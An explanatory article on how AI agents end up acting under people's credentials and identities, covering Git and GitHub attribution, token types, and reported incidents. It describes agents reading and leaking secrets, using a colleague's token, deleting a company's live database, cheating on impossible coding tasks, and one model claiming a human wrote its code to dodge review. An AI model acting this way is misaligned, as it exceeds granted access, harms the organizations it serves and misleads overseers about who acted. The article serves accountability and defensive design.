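# AI agents acting under human identities: borrowed tokens, bot accounts with human roles, and misleading audit trails

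## How computer systems record who did what

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running commands and using online services. These services require proof of identity, and an agent often uses a person's, such as a login already active on a laptop, a key in a settings file or an employee's set of permissions. The service then records that person as the one who acted.

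In a harmless case from January 2026, GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, credited a developer's account with code that an AI agent had written. The developer, whose username is kody-w, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. As kody-w recounts in *The Attribution Problem*, the agent copied an open-source project of the programmer Steve Yegge, wrote 338 lines of code for it, uploaded them and opened a pull request, which asks a project's maintainers to merge a change. The maintainers merged it on January 25. The developer wrote none of the code and learned of the contribution only weeks later, when someone mentioned it. The kody-w account's picture appears in the project's list of contributors. The pull request's description discloses the agent in one sentence, "Generated with Claude Code".

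The records named the developer without anyone forging them, because the agent ran on a computer the developer had long ago set up for personal use, and each program recorded the name already stored there.

### Credentials, accounts and roles

Before a service carries out a request, it establishes who is making the request (authentication) and whether that party may do what the request asks (authorization). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, frames authorization for agents as whether this agent may take this action, for this person or organization, at this moment. Services usually check only whether the account that owns the credential may take the action, without considering the agent.

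A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, now often combined with a code from the owner's phone. Programs cannot easily read codes off a phone, so services also issue credentials for software, and GitHub no longer accepts passwords for uploading code from the command line. One substitute is the personal access token, a string that a user creates so that software can act on a service as that user. According to Microsoft's *Identify supported Access Tokens*, such a token belongs to one specific user and follows that user's access to organizations and code. An OAuth token has a similar effect, but the service issues it to an application after the user approves that application on a consent screen. An SSH key is a pair of files. The user keeps the private half on their computer and uploads the public half to the service, and any program that can use the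 private half can connect as that user.

A service account is a non-human account that an administrator creates for a program, and a bot account is one that software, rather than a person, uses on a service. In everyday use the two terms overlap. Imperial College London's *Service accounts*, a guide for its programmers, treats them as synonyms, while GitHub uses "machine user" for an ordinary user account opened for automation. The Imperial guide recommends service accounts partly because changes a program makes with a personal token appear under the token owner's name, which makes them hard to tell from changes made by hand.

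A GitHub App is software that its maker registers with GitHub under the app's own name and that an organization can install with permissions it chooses. According to GitHub's list of credential types, an app's installation token belongs to the installed app, whereas its user access token belongs to the account of the user who authorized it. The same app can therefore act as itself or as an employee, and the difference matters for the record.

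A role is a named set of permissions given to an account. One role might allow an account to read a project, and another to change or delete it. Roles only control what an account is authorized to do. If a company lets a tool work under an engineer's role, the tool can do what the engineer can do, and an investigator can learn little from the role's name about which of them took a given action.

A program sends a request with a token attached. The service looks up the account the token belongs to, checks that both the account and the token allow the action, performs it, and records the account's name. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which whoever holds them can use without further proof of being entitled to them. The service may also record details such as the country or network address the request came from, but these do not establish who or what held the token. According to its documentation,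 GitHub therefore attributes any action you take to your user account. In practice, "you" means anything that presents your credentials.

That shortcut worked well enough when tokens were used in scripts. The owner had usually written the script, or could at least read it and predict what it would do, so little information was lost by treating its actions as the owner's. An agent, however, chooses its steps as it runs. In kody-w's case, the account's owner had not known that the agent would choose to contribute to someone else's project.

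### The names attached to one Git push

Software development is a good place to study the problem because a single upload can carry several names, only some of which have been verified. Most developers use a program called Git to keep the history of their code. A commit is one saved change, which Git creates on the developer's own computer. A push sends commits to a server such as GitHub. The two steps get the user's identity from different sources.

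Git records two names as text for each commit: the author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who entered it into the history. They are usually the same person. According to the Git manual, Git takes each name and email address from certain environment variables (settings that apply to the commands being run) if those exist, then from its configuration, and as a last resort from the computer's user name and host name. The manual does not require a particular form for the name and says it "has no effect on authentication". When Claude Code made its commits on kody-w's machine, Git filled in kody-w.

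GitHub compares the email address in a commit with its users' addresses and, on a match, links the commit to that user's profile, which makes the commit's author details look more reliable than they are. GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* treats links to the wrong user as an ordinary configuration problem and notes that the link gives that user no access to the code. A person whose picture appears beside a commit may therefore have had nothing to do with it.

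GitHub does require and check a credential for each push, and its *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* describes a history that connects each push with an authenticated user. GitHub also separates commits from the push in the automatic notices it sends to other programs. Its *Webhook events and payloads* documents that a push notice contains the list of commits and, separately, a pusher and a sender. GitHub warns developers not to assume that the sender always identifies the person who caused an event, since some events have no user behind them and carry a placeholder account called "ghost".

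| Name | Where it comes from | What GitHub checks |
|---|---|---|
| Commit author and committer | Text from settings on the computer that made the commit | Nothing, beyond matching the email address to a profile |
| Signer, if there is a signature | A private key available on that computer | That the signature fits the commit and a public key GitHub accepts |
| Pusher | The credential sent with the push | That the credential is valid and allows the upload |
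| Author of the pull request | The credential behind the request to open it | That the credential is valid and allows the request |

The name on a commit and the account GitHub records for the push come from different sources, so they can disagree. Poehnelt's *Agent Identity for Git Commits* gives a recipe for keeping an agent's work separate from its owner's. The developer opens a GitHub account for the bot, creates an SSH key for it, sets four environment variables with the bot's name and address for each commit, and selects the bot's key for each push. A developer who follows only the commit half gets commits in the bot's name that GitHub records as the developer's pushes. Following only the push half produces commits in the developer's name that GitHub records as the bot's pushes. The recipe also depends on the agent following a file of written instructions. If the agent leaves out the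 variables, Git uses the person's settings. Poehnelt concedes that the "proper" approach is to run agents in an isolated environment with no access to the owner's real credentials, but suggests that this takes too much time.

A signature strengthens the weakest of these names, the one on a Git commit. The developer's software uses a private key to compute a code from the commit's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code fits. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that GitHub marks such commits "Verified". Unsigned commits carry no mark by default, so a reader has to notice that the mark is missing. Users can turn on vigilant mode, which labels their unsigned commits "Unverified". GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* says GitHub offers this mode because Git lets anyone set the author and committer.

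A commit signature proves only that someone or something had the use of a key. Git has a setting that signs every commit automatically, and GitHub lets a user register the same SSH key for connecting and for signing. If a developer's computer is set up both ways, an agent's commits there would be signed with the developer's key and marked "Verified", and the signature would add nothing that the push did not already show. Commits that a bot signs through GitHub are more informative. GitHub verifies them only if the request comes from the authenticated app or bot and includes no custom author or committer, so the name on the commit must be that of the authenticated app or bot.

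The mark also stays on the commit even if the key's owner later revokes the key or leaves the organization, because GitHub stores the result of its check with the commit and does not repeat the check.

Organizations also have the audit log, a system's record of which account did what, and when. According to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*, an entry can contain the actor, the action, the project, the time, the country and, for anything done outside the website, how the actor authenticated. The authentication details became more precise with GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023), when the log began to include the type of token or key behind a Git operation and a hash of it, a fingerprint that anyone with the token can compute but nobody can turn back into the token.

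The fingerprint identifies the credential, and that can be enough. If a developer made one token for the agent and used it for nothing else, the hash separates the agent's actions from the developer's even though every entry names the developer. If the agent borrowed the token that the developer's own scripts use, all the entries look alike. An investigator also needs the token or its hash to begin with, since GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* describes a search that starts from that value. And there is little time: the log covers 180 days in general but keeps Git events for only seven. An organization that heard about an unexpected push as late as kody-w did would find the entry gone. (An agent with an identity of its own is easier to find; GitHub's search examples include Copilot, its in-house agent, as an actor.)

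### Impersonation and delegation

The technical vocabulary for acting under another's identity comes from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues on swapping one security token for another. It distinguishes two ways a party A can act for a party B. Under impersonation, A receives B's rights within defined limits and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the receiving system can tell that A is acting as B's representative. Impersonation is like an assistant signing a letter with the director's signature stamp, while delegation is like the assistant signing in their own name "for the director".

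An agent impersonates a person when it acts so that the receiving system can identify only the person. In delegation, the agent acts for a person and the system can identify both of them.

Under the standard, impersonation does not require an intent to deceive. Jones and colleagues describe it as a configuration that an administrator might choose for good reasons, perhaps with a time limit or for a single use, and they allow that some parts of the identity system may be aware of it. Whether something counts as impersonation depends on the information that reaches the receiving system. The pull request from kody-w's account disclosed the agent in its description, and the developer had no wish to mislead anyone, but it was still impersonation because GitHub had only kody-w's identity to check and record. A disclosure in the description helps only if someone reads it, and kody-w notes that a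 maintainer might look only at the code and at the profile of an established human contributor. The developer would like commits to include a standard "Generated-By" line that GitHub could display. That line would be easier to find than a sentence in a description, but, like the author field, it would be text that the committing program supplies.

Impersonation is common partly because it needs no new account or administrator and limits the agent to what the person may do. Recording only the user seems right for a tool that completes a line of code while the user watches, but it becomes more of a problem as agents act more independently. South finds that agents often act indistinguishably from users, considers this a gap in accountability, and wants delegation to replace impersonation. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) cite figures of 21.9% for organizations that treat agents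 as identities in their own right and 45.6% for shared API keys, which several programs use. They say that other organizations let agents inherit human credentials. A shared key leaves a poorer record than a borrowed token because its entries may not be traceable to any one person or program.

When an agent has a bot account, the record identifies the agent but may omit the requester, the person who asked for the task. Full delegation requires both names, so a bot account alone does not amount to delegation either. The standard provides for tokens with a separate field for each name.

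### Three questions for any incident

When an agent has acted under a borrowed identity, a reviewer needs to establish whose authority it used, which names the record contains, and what somebody had to revoke to stop it. These three answers can involve different people.

An agent acts with the authority of the account whose credential it uses, and that account may not belong to the person who made the request. For example, an agent can carry out one person's request with a colleague's token. In the kody-w case, the authority was the developer's own, but nobody had asked for that particular contribution.

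The names in the commit, the push, the pull request and the audit log each come from their own source. Attribution, or establishing which person or agent performed an action, often means finding where these records differ. The names on kody-w's pull request all matched, but this was no evidence of who wrote the code, because they all came from one person's computer.

Revocation means cancelling a credential or permission before it would expire. kody-w reports no revocation and asks instead for a log of every copy, push and pull request an agent makes. Who can revoke a credential, and how fast, depends on its type. On GitHub, an installed app's token expires after an hour, but the older "classic" personal access token has no such limit. Its owner can delete it, and anyone who has the token string can revoke it by submitting it to GitHub. Organization owners cannot see individual classic tokens,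 but they can bar all of them from the organization. Deleting a token that a person and an agent share also stops the person's scripts that use it, and GitHub warns that revoking credentials across a whole enterprise could take months of work to undo. If an organization owner revokes a newer, "fine-grained" personal access token, any SSH keys created with it keep working.

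## Tokens left where an agent can read them: a GitLab token and the PocketOS deletion

A coding agent on a developer's laptop runs under the developer's user account. Unless someone restricts it, it can open any file the developer can open and use any login the developer has left active. That is how kody-w's agent could publish code without anyone typing a password. At two companies in 2026, agents had access to credentials that staff had left in files. One agent sent a file of passwords to an outside AI service ten times, and the other used the credentials it found to delete a company's live database.

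### How a person's token reaches an agent

Environment variables are the easiest way for an agent to get a token, because a program passes them on to every program it starts. If a developer sets GITLAB_TOKEN in a terminal window for a script and later starts an agent in the same window, the agent and every command it runs inherit the variable. One short command prints all the variables. Some agents can filter what they pass on. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, describes a setting that gives commands an empty or trimmed set of variables, and a filter for names that contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. A name filter would miss a password inside a variable called DATABASE_URL, where many programs look for one.

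Agents that run on a provider's servers have the same weakness. According to Anthropic, each cloud session of Claude Code copies the user's stored values into ordinary variables when it starts, and any command can read them. Anthropic therefore advises users not to store keys among these values. Sessions already running keep the values they started with, even if the user deletes a key from the settings.

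Agents can also find credentials in configuration files. Many projects keep passwords and tokens in a text file, usually named .env, that the software loads when it starts. An agent may read this file while learning how the project works. Developers also write instruction files that an agent loads at the start of a session, and some put credentials in them. *The New .env*, from the security vendor Radware, found hundreds of public GitHub projects with a live password or key in an instruction file.

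One setting may not be enough to keep an agent from reading a file. Claude Code's sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the commands the agent runs, is off by default and covers only shell commands, according to Anthropic. The agent's built-in file-reading tool runs outside it. A developer who turns the sandbox on and lists a credentials file as unreadable stops the agent from printing that file with a command, but needs a separate permission rule to stop the file-reading tool from opening it.

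An existing command-line login leaves fewer traces than either of these. Tools such as GitHub's command-line program have the user log in once, then save the login. An agent that runs the same tool uses the saved login and acts as the user. The token never has to appear in the agent's conversation, so a search of the conversation for exposed secrets finds nothing, and the service records the agent's actions as the user's.

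Users also paste tokens into the prompt, for instance after a command fails for lack of permission. The token becomes part of the conversation, which the agent's software sends to the company that runs the model, and the agent copies it into commands. The token can then end up in files. Claude Code asks for approval before it runs many commands and offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* from GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code, this answer saves the exact command, including any token, to a settings file in the project folder. Later sessions can then open a file containing a token that the user meant for one command. Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file, but only on that developer's computer, so other copies of the project don't have this protection.

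In November 2026 the application security company Apiiro reported 104,185 copies of this file in public projects. By GitLab's account of the findings, 1,122 of them, or about 1%, contained at least one secret. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected projects, so the agent had often helped to publish the secrets. Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts and in the memory files that agents keep between sessions. Common scanning tools miss many of these secrets because they look for the typical format of a key, and a password typed into a command can be any word.

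### Why automated workflows end up with personal tokens

Running agents in GitHub Actions pushes people towards a personal token even when a better credential is already in place. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a project. A typical workflow runs the tests each time someone pushes code. Developers also run agents inside workflows, for example to fix a reported bug and open a pull request.

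GitHub creates a new token, called GITHUB_TOKEN, at the start of each job. It is a relatively good credential. According to GitHub, it belongs to an app that GitHub installs on the project, works only in that project, and expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. Changes made with it do not appear under an employee's name.

GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* states that events caused by the built-in token do not normally start new workflow runs. The rule prevents endless loops, in which a workflow that runs on every push also pushes code and so triggers itself again. As a side effect, when an agent uses the token to push a fix, the push does not start the project's tests.

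GitHub makes two exceptions. Explicit requests to start a workflow always work. When a workflow uses the token to open, update or reopen a pull request, GitHub now creates the test runs but holds them until someone with write access approves them. GitHub's documentation did not yet list the pull-request exception in May 2026, so until recently an agent's pull request could sit untested.

The usual remedy on forums was to swap tokens. In *Action that opens a PR not trigger another workflow*, a user whose second workflow would not start learned that a personal access token would fix it. *Push from Action does not trigger subsequent action* contains the same advice, but one participant objects that a personal token gives the workflow far greater privileges than it needs. GitHub lists two ways around the limit, a personal token and a token from a GitHub App that the organization registers. The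 second takes more work because someone has to create the app and store its private key.

Both options start the tests without the approval click, so people who want an agent to work unattended still have a reason to choose one of them. With the personal token, the agent's work appears under an employee's name, and the agent can do anything else the token allows, possibly in other projects and for months.

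### How many developers leave access in place

Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports that 40% of the developers surveyed give agents persistent access to systems or credentials, meaning access that nobody revokes when the task is finished. 1Password sells products for managing passwords and access. The online survey ran from May 26 to June 3, 2026, and covered 1,000 full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half in development, so the 40% is about 200 people.

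1Password has a commercial interest in the result. Atwell's article recommends access that expires with each task and ends with a link to a 1Password product. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, the company is also building a broker that would tie each credential to a specific agent and the person who authorized it. In a later post promoting its access product, 1Password applied the 40% figure to "technical employees" in general, although Atwell gives it for developers only.

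The survey figure is a self-reported answer to a broad question, though none of this makes it wrong. Persistent access could mean a key that reads a test database or one that administers the whole company, and the figure includes both without distinguishing them. The sample also leaves out small firms such as PocketOS.

The answers about storage are more useful for understanding how agents come across tokens. Asked how they typically handle secrets, 60% of all respondents said they used a dedicated secrets manager, 30% used an environment file, and 25% wrote secrets directly into code, scripts or configuration files. Respondents could choose several answers, and Atwell counts 64% who mixed secure and insecure methods. A company that buys a secrets manager may therefore still have copies of its secrets elsewhere. Among developers, 65% said their employer expected or encouraged them to use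 agents, but only 33% said they had a secure way to do so.

### The GitLab token and the file around it

In November 2026, TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reported that written instructions at an unnamed company had led an agent to a file containing far more than the agent needed. The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor that says it found the case with AI Scout, its product for observing how staff use AI. NordLayer has a commercial interest in the story because it sells this kind of monitoring, and no other party has described the incident. The details are specific, though, and fit the routes above.

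A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The assistant needed a GitLab access token to fetch them, and the project's instructions listed its location in an environment file. The same file held passwords for the live systems, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

The assistant needed one line of the file but read all of it. The model ran on an outside company's servers, and an agent's software sends the model whatever its tools return, so each reading sent every password in the file to that company. This happened in 10 separate sessions over three weeks. Vakaris Noreika, a cybersecurity expert at NordLayer, attributes such repetition to agents not retaining rules from one session to the next. A better memory would not have prevented it here, because the standing instructions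 pointed every new session to the same file.

Then the assistant started work in a fresh copy of the project that had no such file. Without stopping to ask, it printed all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It wrote only afterward that it had "leaked secrets into this session's tool output" and recommended replacing them.

TechRadar does not report that anyone misused the credentials, but the incident still made it harder to tell who had used them. GitLab would have recorded the assistant's requests under the token owner's account, whoever that was. Once copies of the production passwords had left the company, a login with one of them was also weaker evidence that an employee or one of the company's programs had made it.

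NordLayer described a second incident in which the employee took the initiative. The company had connected an AI assistant to its internal documentation in Confluence through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI models to other software. The connection appeared to block the pages the employee wanted. The employee asked whether a newly created API token would offer another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did. TechRadar suggests that the employee may only have wanted convenience. The workaround resembles the swap of tokens in GitHub workflows. In both cases, the approved credential gave narrow access, a user could create a broader one in a few minutes, and the agent then used it.

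### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an angry account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

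The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. According to Crane, it decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then used the token to send Railway a single volumeDelete request. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the request deleted both in nine seconds.

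Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service, but it could do far more. Crane writes that Railway did not warn of this when it issued the token, and that PocketOS would never have stored it in a file if anyone had known.

Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", with an administrator's full powers. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, describes account tokens that cover everything in a user's account, workspace tokens for one team's area, project tokens for a single project or one environment within it, and OAuth for outside applications. Crane's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab accepts that the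 screen for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path led to the widest access.

Railway is right that narrower tokens exist, contrary to Crane's claim. But Abdelwahab's first three types differ in where a token works, and the post does not mention any way to make a token that can only change domains. Custom domains usually belong to the live service, so a project token for Crane's purpose would probably have had to cover the production environment, where the database was. Crane's complaint about operations therefore still stands.

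Railway could not have recognized the agent from the request. The command that both sides published contains a token and the volume's identifier, with no mention of an agent. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system carried out the request as it would have for a command-line tool or an automated job. This was impersonation in the OAuth standard's sense. The public knows that an agent sent the command because Crane had the agent's session and chose to publish its contents.

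When asked in the same session to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected, and that it had not checked whether the environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. Crane calls this a confession and presents it as the agent's statement on the record, but it is weaker evidence than the command itself. A language model asked about an earlier step composes an explanation from the conversation so far, and that explanation can be plausible without being the real cause.

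The text is more useful for the rule it quotes, which barred the agent from running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, so the rule, read literally, did not forbid it. The agent later argued, correctly, that the deletion was far worse than anything the rule named, but it made that connection only when Crane asked.

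Reports differ on how much data PocketOS got back, mostly because they describe different days. When Crane wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not say whether recovery was possible. PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning its customers had no bookings for people who arrived to collect cars. Crane was rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Techzine, which retells this account, states that PocketOS could not fully recover data from recent months.

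On April 27 Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had sent a message saying the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) includes that message and describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Techzine's account most likely reflects the first weekend. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. The recovery did not undo the weekend's disruption, and PocketOS has not published a count of restored records.

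Railway's main change was to make deletions through its API reversible. Its website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but API deletions took effect at once. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, extends the 48-hour delay to API deletions, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. People at Railway already knew about the gap. In the support thread *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a customer asked Railway to recover a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that API deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

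Railway has promised to reconsider how it presents its token types. It also now lets a team register an SSH key that belongs to the workspace, so automated jobs can connect as the workspace instead of as a user. That improves the record of those jobs, but it would not have affected Crane's token.

### Which single fix would have worked

The PocketOS deletion happened because the agent could reach the token, the token allowed too much, and the agent chose to use it. Correcting any one of these faults would have prevented the deletion. In the GitLab case, by contrast, most single fixes would have failed.

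A token that could only edit domains would have saved PocketOS's database. The request to delete the volume would have failed, and the agent's bad guess would have done no harm. In the GitLab case, the token's scope hardly matters, because the token was in the same file as the production passwords. Even if it could only read one project, the assistant would still have sent the token and the passwords to the model provider. Keeping the GitLab token in its own file would have made the 10 readings far less serious, but it would not have stopped the assistant from printing the environment variables afterwards.

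Hiding the credential seems like the more general fix, and it would have worked at PocketOS if the agent had found no other route to Railway. The GitLab case shows the risk of hiding only some credentials. In the fresh copy of the project, the file happened to be out of the assistant's reach, and the assistant exposed more secrets than before. To prevent the whole incident, the company would have had to keep its passwords out of every place the assistant could read, while still giving it a way to fetch the code.

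Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a design in which the agent works in a sealed environment that never contains the user's real GitHub credential. The agent's Git program presents a limited substitute to a proxy, a program outside the environment. The proxy checks the request, for instance that the push goes only to the permitted branch, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. A similar arrangement for GitLab would have let the assistant fetch the proposed changes without seeing any token, and the project's instructions would have had no reason to mention the file. Checking requests is as important as hiding the token, because a proxy that attached Crane's account token to every request without examining it would still have let the agent delete the database.

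Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol, where the user logs in through a browser, chooses which projects to share, and leaves no token on the computer. The post goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. PocketOS's agent bypassed the intended tools and wrote its own request, and an agent could do the same with an old token left in a file.

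The same objection applies to a popular proposal from the security industry. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Aaron Rose of Check Point argues that an agent needs its own account, minimal permissions and its own audit trail. That would give a much better record of what the agent did with its own account. But if Crane's token had still been in the file, the agent could have switched to it, and Railway would again have seen only the account holder.

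The PocketOS agent would not have deleted anything if it had stopped at the credential mismatch and asked, and the assistant in the GitLab case would not have printed the variables if it had stopped at the missing file. The 10 earlier readings are harder to attribute to the assistant's choices, because it was following the project's instructions, which were a human decision. It could have extracted only the line it needed, but that would still have put the GitLab token into its conversation.

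Nobody can yet rely on an agent to stop itself. PocketOS had written rules, but Crane concludes that such rules are advisory and that the systems the agent calls have to enforce them. In *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity reported that, without being asked, the agent read a .env file, printed the tokens of several Telegram bots and used them to contact Telegram. In Anthropic's own pilot of Claude Opus 4.6, the model at PocketOS, an agent knowingly used a colleague's token. Human approval of each command helps only if the person understands the command. The command at PocketOS identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and did not show that the volume held live data.

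Railway's 48-hour delay corrects none of the three faults. An agent that finds an account token can still order the same deletion, although the customer now has two days to notice and reverse it. This helps greatly with deleted data, but no similar delay exists for exposed secrets. The company in the GitLab case could not recall its passwords from the model provider's servers. It had to find, revoke and replace every credential that had been in the file or the variables, which depends on knowing who can revoke each one and what else would stop working.

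## An agent that used a colleague's token: Anthropic's pilot of Claude Opus 4.6

While Anthropic was finishing Claude Opus 4.6, its staff used successive versions of the model for their own work. Anthropic described the problems that arose in the model's system card, a safety-testing report published with the model, in February 2026. They included two incidents in which the agent used credentials that nobody had given it for the task. An agent running the same model later did this at PocketOS, but in one of Anthropic's incidents the agent also knew that the token was someone else's.

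A staff member asked the agent to open a pull request on GitHub, but the agent had no GitHub login. Instead of asking the staff member to log in, it searched for another way and found a misplaced personal access token on an internal system. Anthropic writes that the model was aware the token belonged to a different user and used it anyway. The system card does not quote the session, so readers cannot check what the model wrote about the token.

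The other incident involved Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. Staff had deliberately given it broad permissions on the computer where it ran, and it found a Slack token there. It used the token to post a message from its user's account to a bot that answers questions about the knowledge base. The message was in a public channel, meaning one open to the organization's members in general.

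### What GitHub and Slack would have shown

Anthropic has not published the records of either incident, so this account is an inference from how the two services work.

GitHub would have listed the token's owner as the author of the pull request and, if the agent also used the token to push the code, as the pusher. The commits would probably have carried the requester's name, taken from the settings on the computer where the agent worked. A reviewer would then have seen one employee's pull request containing another employee's commits, which is common enough on a team that few people would question it. Nothing would have shown that an agent was involved unless it had added a line about itself, as Claude Code did in kody-w's pull request.

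The token's owner might have learned of the pull request only when reviewers started asking about it. The audit log would have wrongly attributed it to the owner, since the log would have contained their name and their token's fingerprint. An investigator would have had to look for indirect evidence, such as a network address that matched the agent's computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar difficulty with agents misled by an attacker, where the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

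On Slack, colleagues in the channel would have seen the user's name beside a message the user had not written. The message may have carried some sign that it was automated, but Anthropic does not mention one. Anyone who asked the user about it would at least have reached the right person, because the user had given the agent its task and could check the session to see what it had done.

The two cases differ most in whose authority the agent used. The agent sent the Slack message under the requester's authority, although the requester had asked only for the larger task. This resembles kody-w's case. The GitHub token belonged to a colleague who had no part in the task. With it, the agent could do whatever the colleague had allowed that token to do, perhaps including things the requester had no permission to do.

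Access would also have been harder to cut off in the GitHub case. The Slack user could have revoked their own token, but the person who requested the pull request could not have disabled the colleague's token by changing their own passwords. Someone would have had either to tell the colleague to delete the token or to submit it to GitHub for revocation.

### How the incidents came to light

Anthropic asked staff several times during the pilot to report surprising or worrying behavior, and it collected other reports informally. The hundreds of observations included the GitHub and Slack incidents.

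Anthropic also looked for problems that nobody had reported. It ran a monitor, built on the earlier model Claude Opus 4.5, over about 10% of the actions that Opus 4.6 took when staff used it in Claude Code. It then used another model to help analyze the flagged actions. Anthropic found further "occasional incidents" of the same kind, including some in which Opus 4.6 aggressively acquired tokens or used overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed.

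Anthropic gives no count of the token incidents and no total for the tasks or actions in the pilot, and "occasional" could describe very different rates. Multiplying the monitor's findings by ten would not give a reliable count, because an incident usually takes several steps and a monitor that sees only one may not recognize the incident. If the sample was random and an incident had three revealing steps, the sample would have included at least one of them about 27% of the time. The monitor might still have classified that step as harmless, since a request made with a colleague's token looks much like one made with the user's own.

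Staff reports have a different weakness, which is that they include only what someone noticed. When an agent opens a pull request under a colleague's name, the requester gets what they asked for and reviewers have little reason to complain. The reports therefore show that Opus 4.6 took tokens in real work more than once, but they probably undercount the incidents. They also cover several unfinished versions of the model, which may have behaved differently from the one Anthropic released.

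The agent also overstepped during the pilot in ways that did not involve tokens. In one case it used an internal tool in an unsupported way, which required setting a variable whose name included DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED. In another it shut down all of the user's processes on a system because it thought one of its own had broken. Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 4.6 about as trustworthy as Opus 4.5 overall.

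### The test with impossible tasks

These reports led Anthropic to test how the model behaves when it cannot do what a user asks. The test used computer-use tasks, in which a model operates ordinary programs through the screen. Anthropic altered each task so that the intended solution was impossible, and planted a shortcut that the user would obviously not want, such as using credentials to get past a login page without checking with the user.

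Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take the planted shortcuts. But it did worse than earlier models on what Anthropic called "over-eager" behavior, which covered other workarounds that went beyond the task without the user's approval. When a task called for forwarding an email that did not exist, the model sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. When a task involved labeling an issue in a project that did not exist, it created both the project and the issue.

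The planted credentials may have been too obvious a temptation to predict the model's behavior in the pilot. A model can learn to avoid shortcuts that look like cheating and still use a stray token that seems like an ordinary way to finish the job.

Anthropic ran the test with different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Some encouraged over-eager behavior and others discouraged it. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 still frequently worked around the obstacles when the prompt discouraged it.

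Anthropic reports that prompting did help in coding, where it could correct "some of" the increase in initiative, and that the company changed Claude Code accordingly. Part of the evidence comes from a separate set of impossible coding problems, on which the model could either give up or cheat. Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of them with minimal instructions and on 23% when the prompt asked it to say if a task was unreasonable. Opus 4.5 cheated on 55% and 35%, respectively.

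This is somewhat encouraging for users of coding agents, since both pilot incidents look more like coding work than like clicking through a screen. But using a colleague's token is different from cheating on a programming problem, and Anthropic did not report testing whether a prompt would prevent it. Even with the better prompt, the model cheated on nearly a quarter of the problems.

The same card reports that Opus 4.6 was, on average, more cautious than Opus 4.5 about destructive actions in more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios. But a good average guarantees little about any single case. The destructive actions included deleting data volumes, which is what the PocketOS agent did two months later.

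### What later models did

By May the over-eager behavior had declined. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that, in a similar test with impossible computer-use tasks, the model was less over-eager than every earlier Claude model under all the system prompts. Prompting reduced the behavior further. Anthropic was by then monitoring most of its internal traffic and still caught an early version of the model trying to guess a system's administrator password.

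Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, describes another incident, in which the model tried to avoid a second review by claiming that a human had written its code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, it tried to rewrite its commits as the human operator's. In the Opus 4.6 pilot, by contrast, the agent's actions appeared under the wrong name as a side effect of the credential it used.

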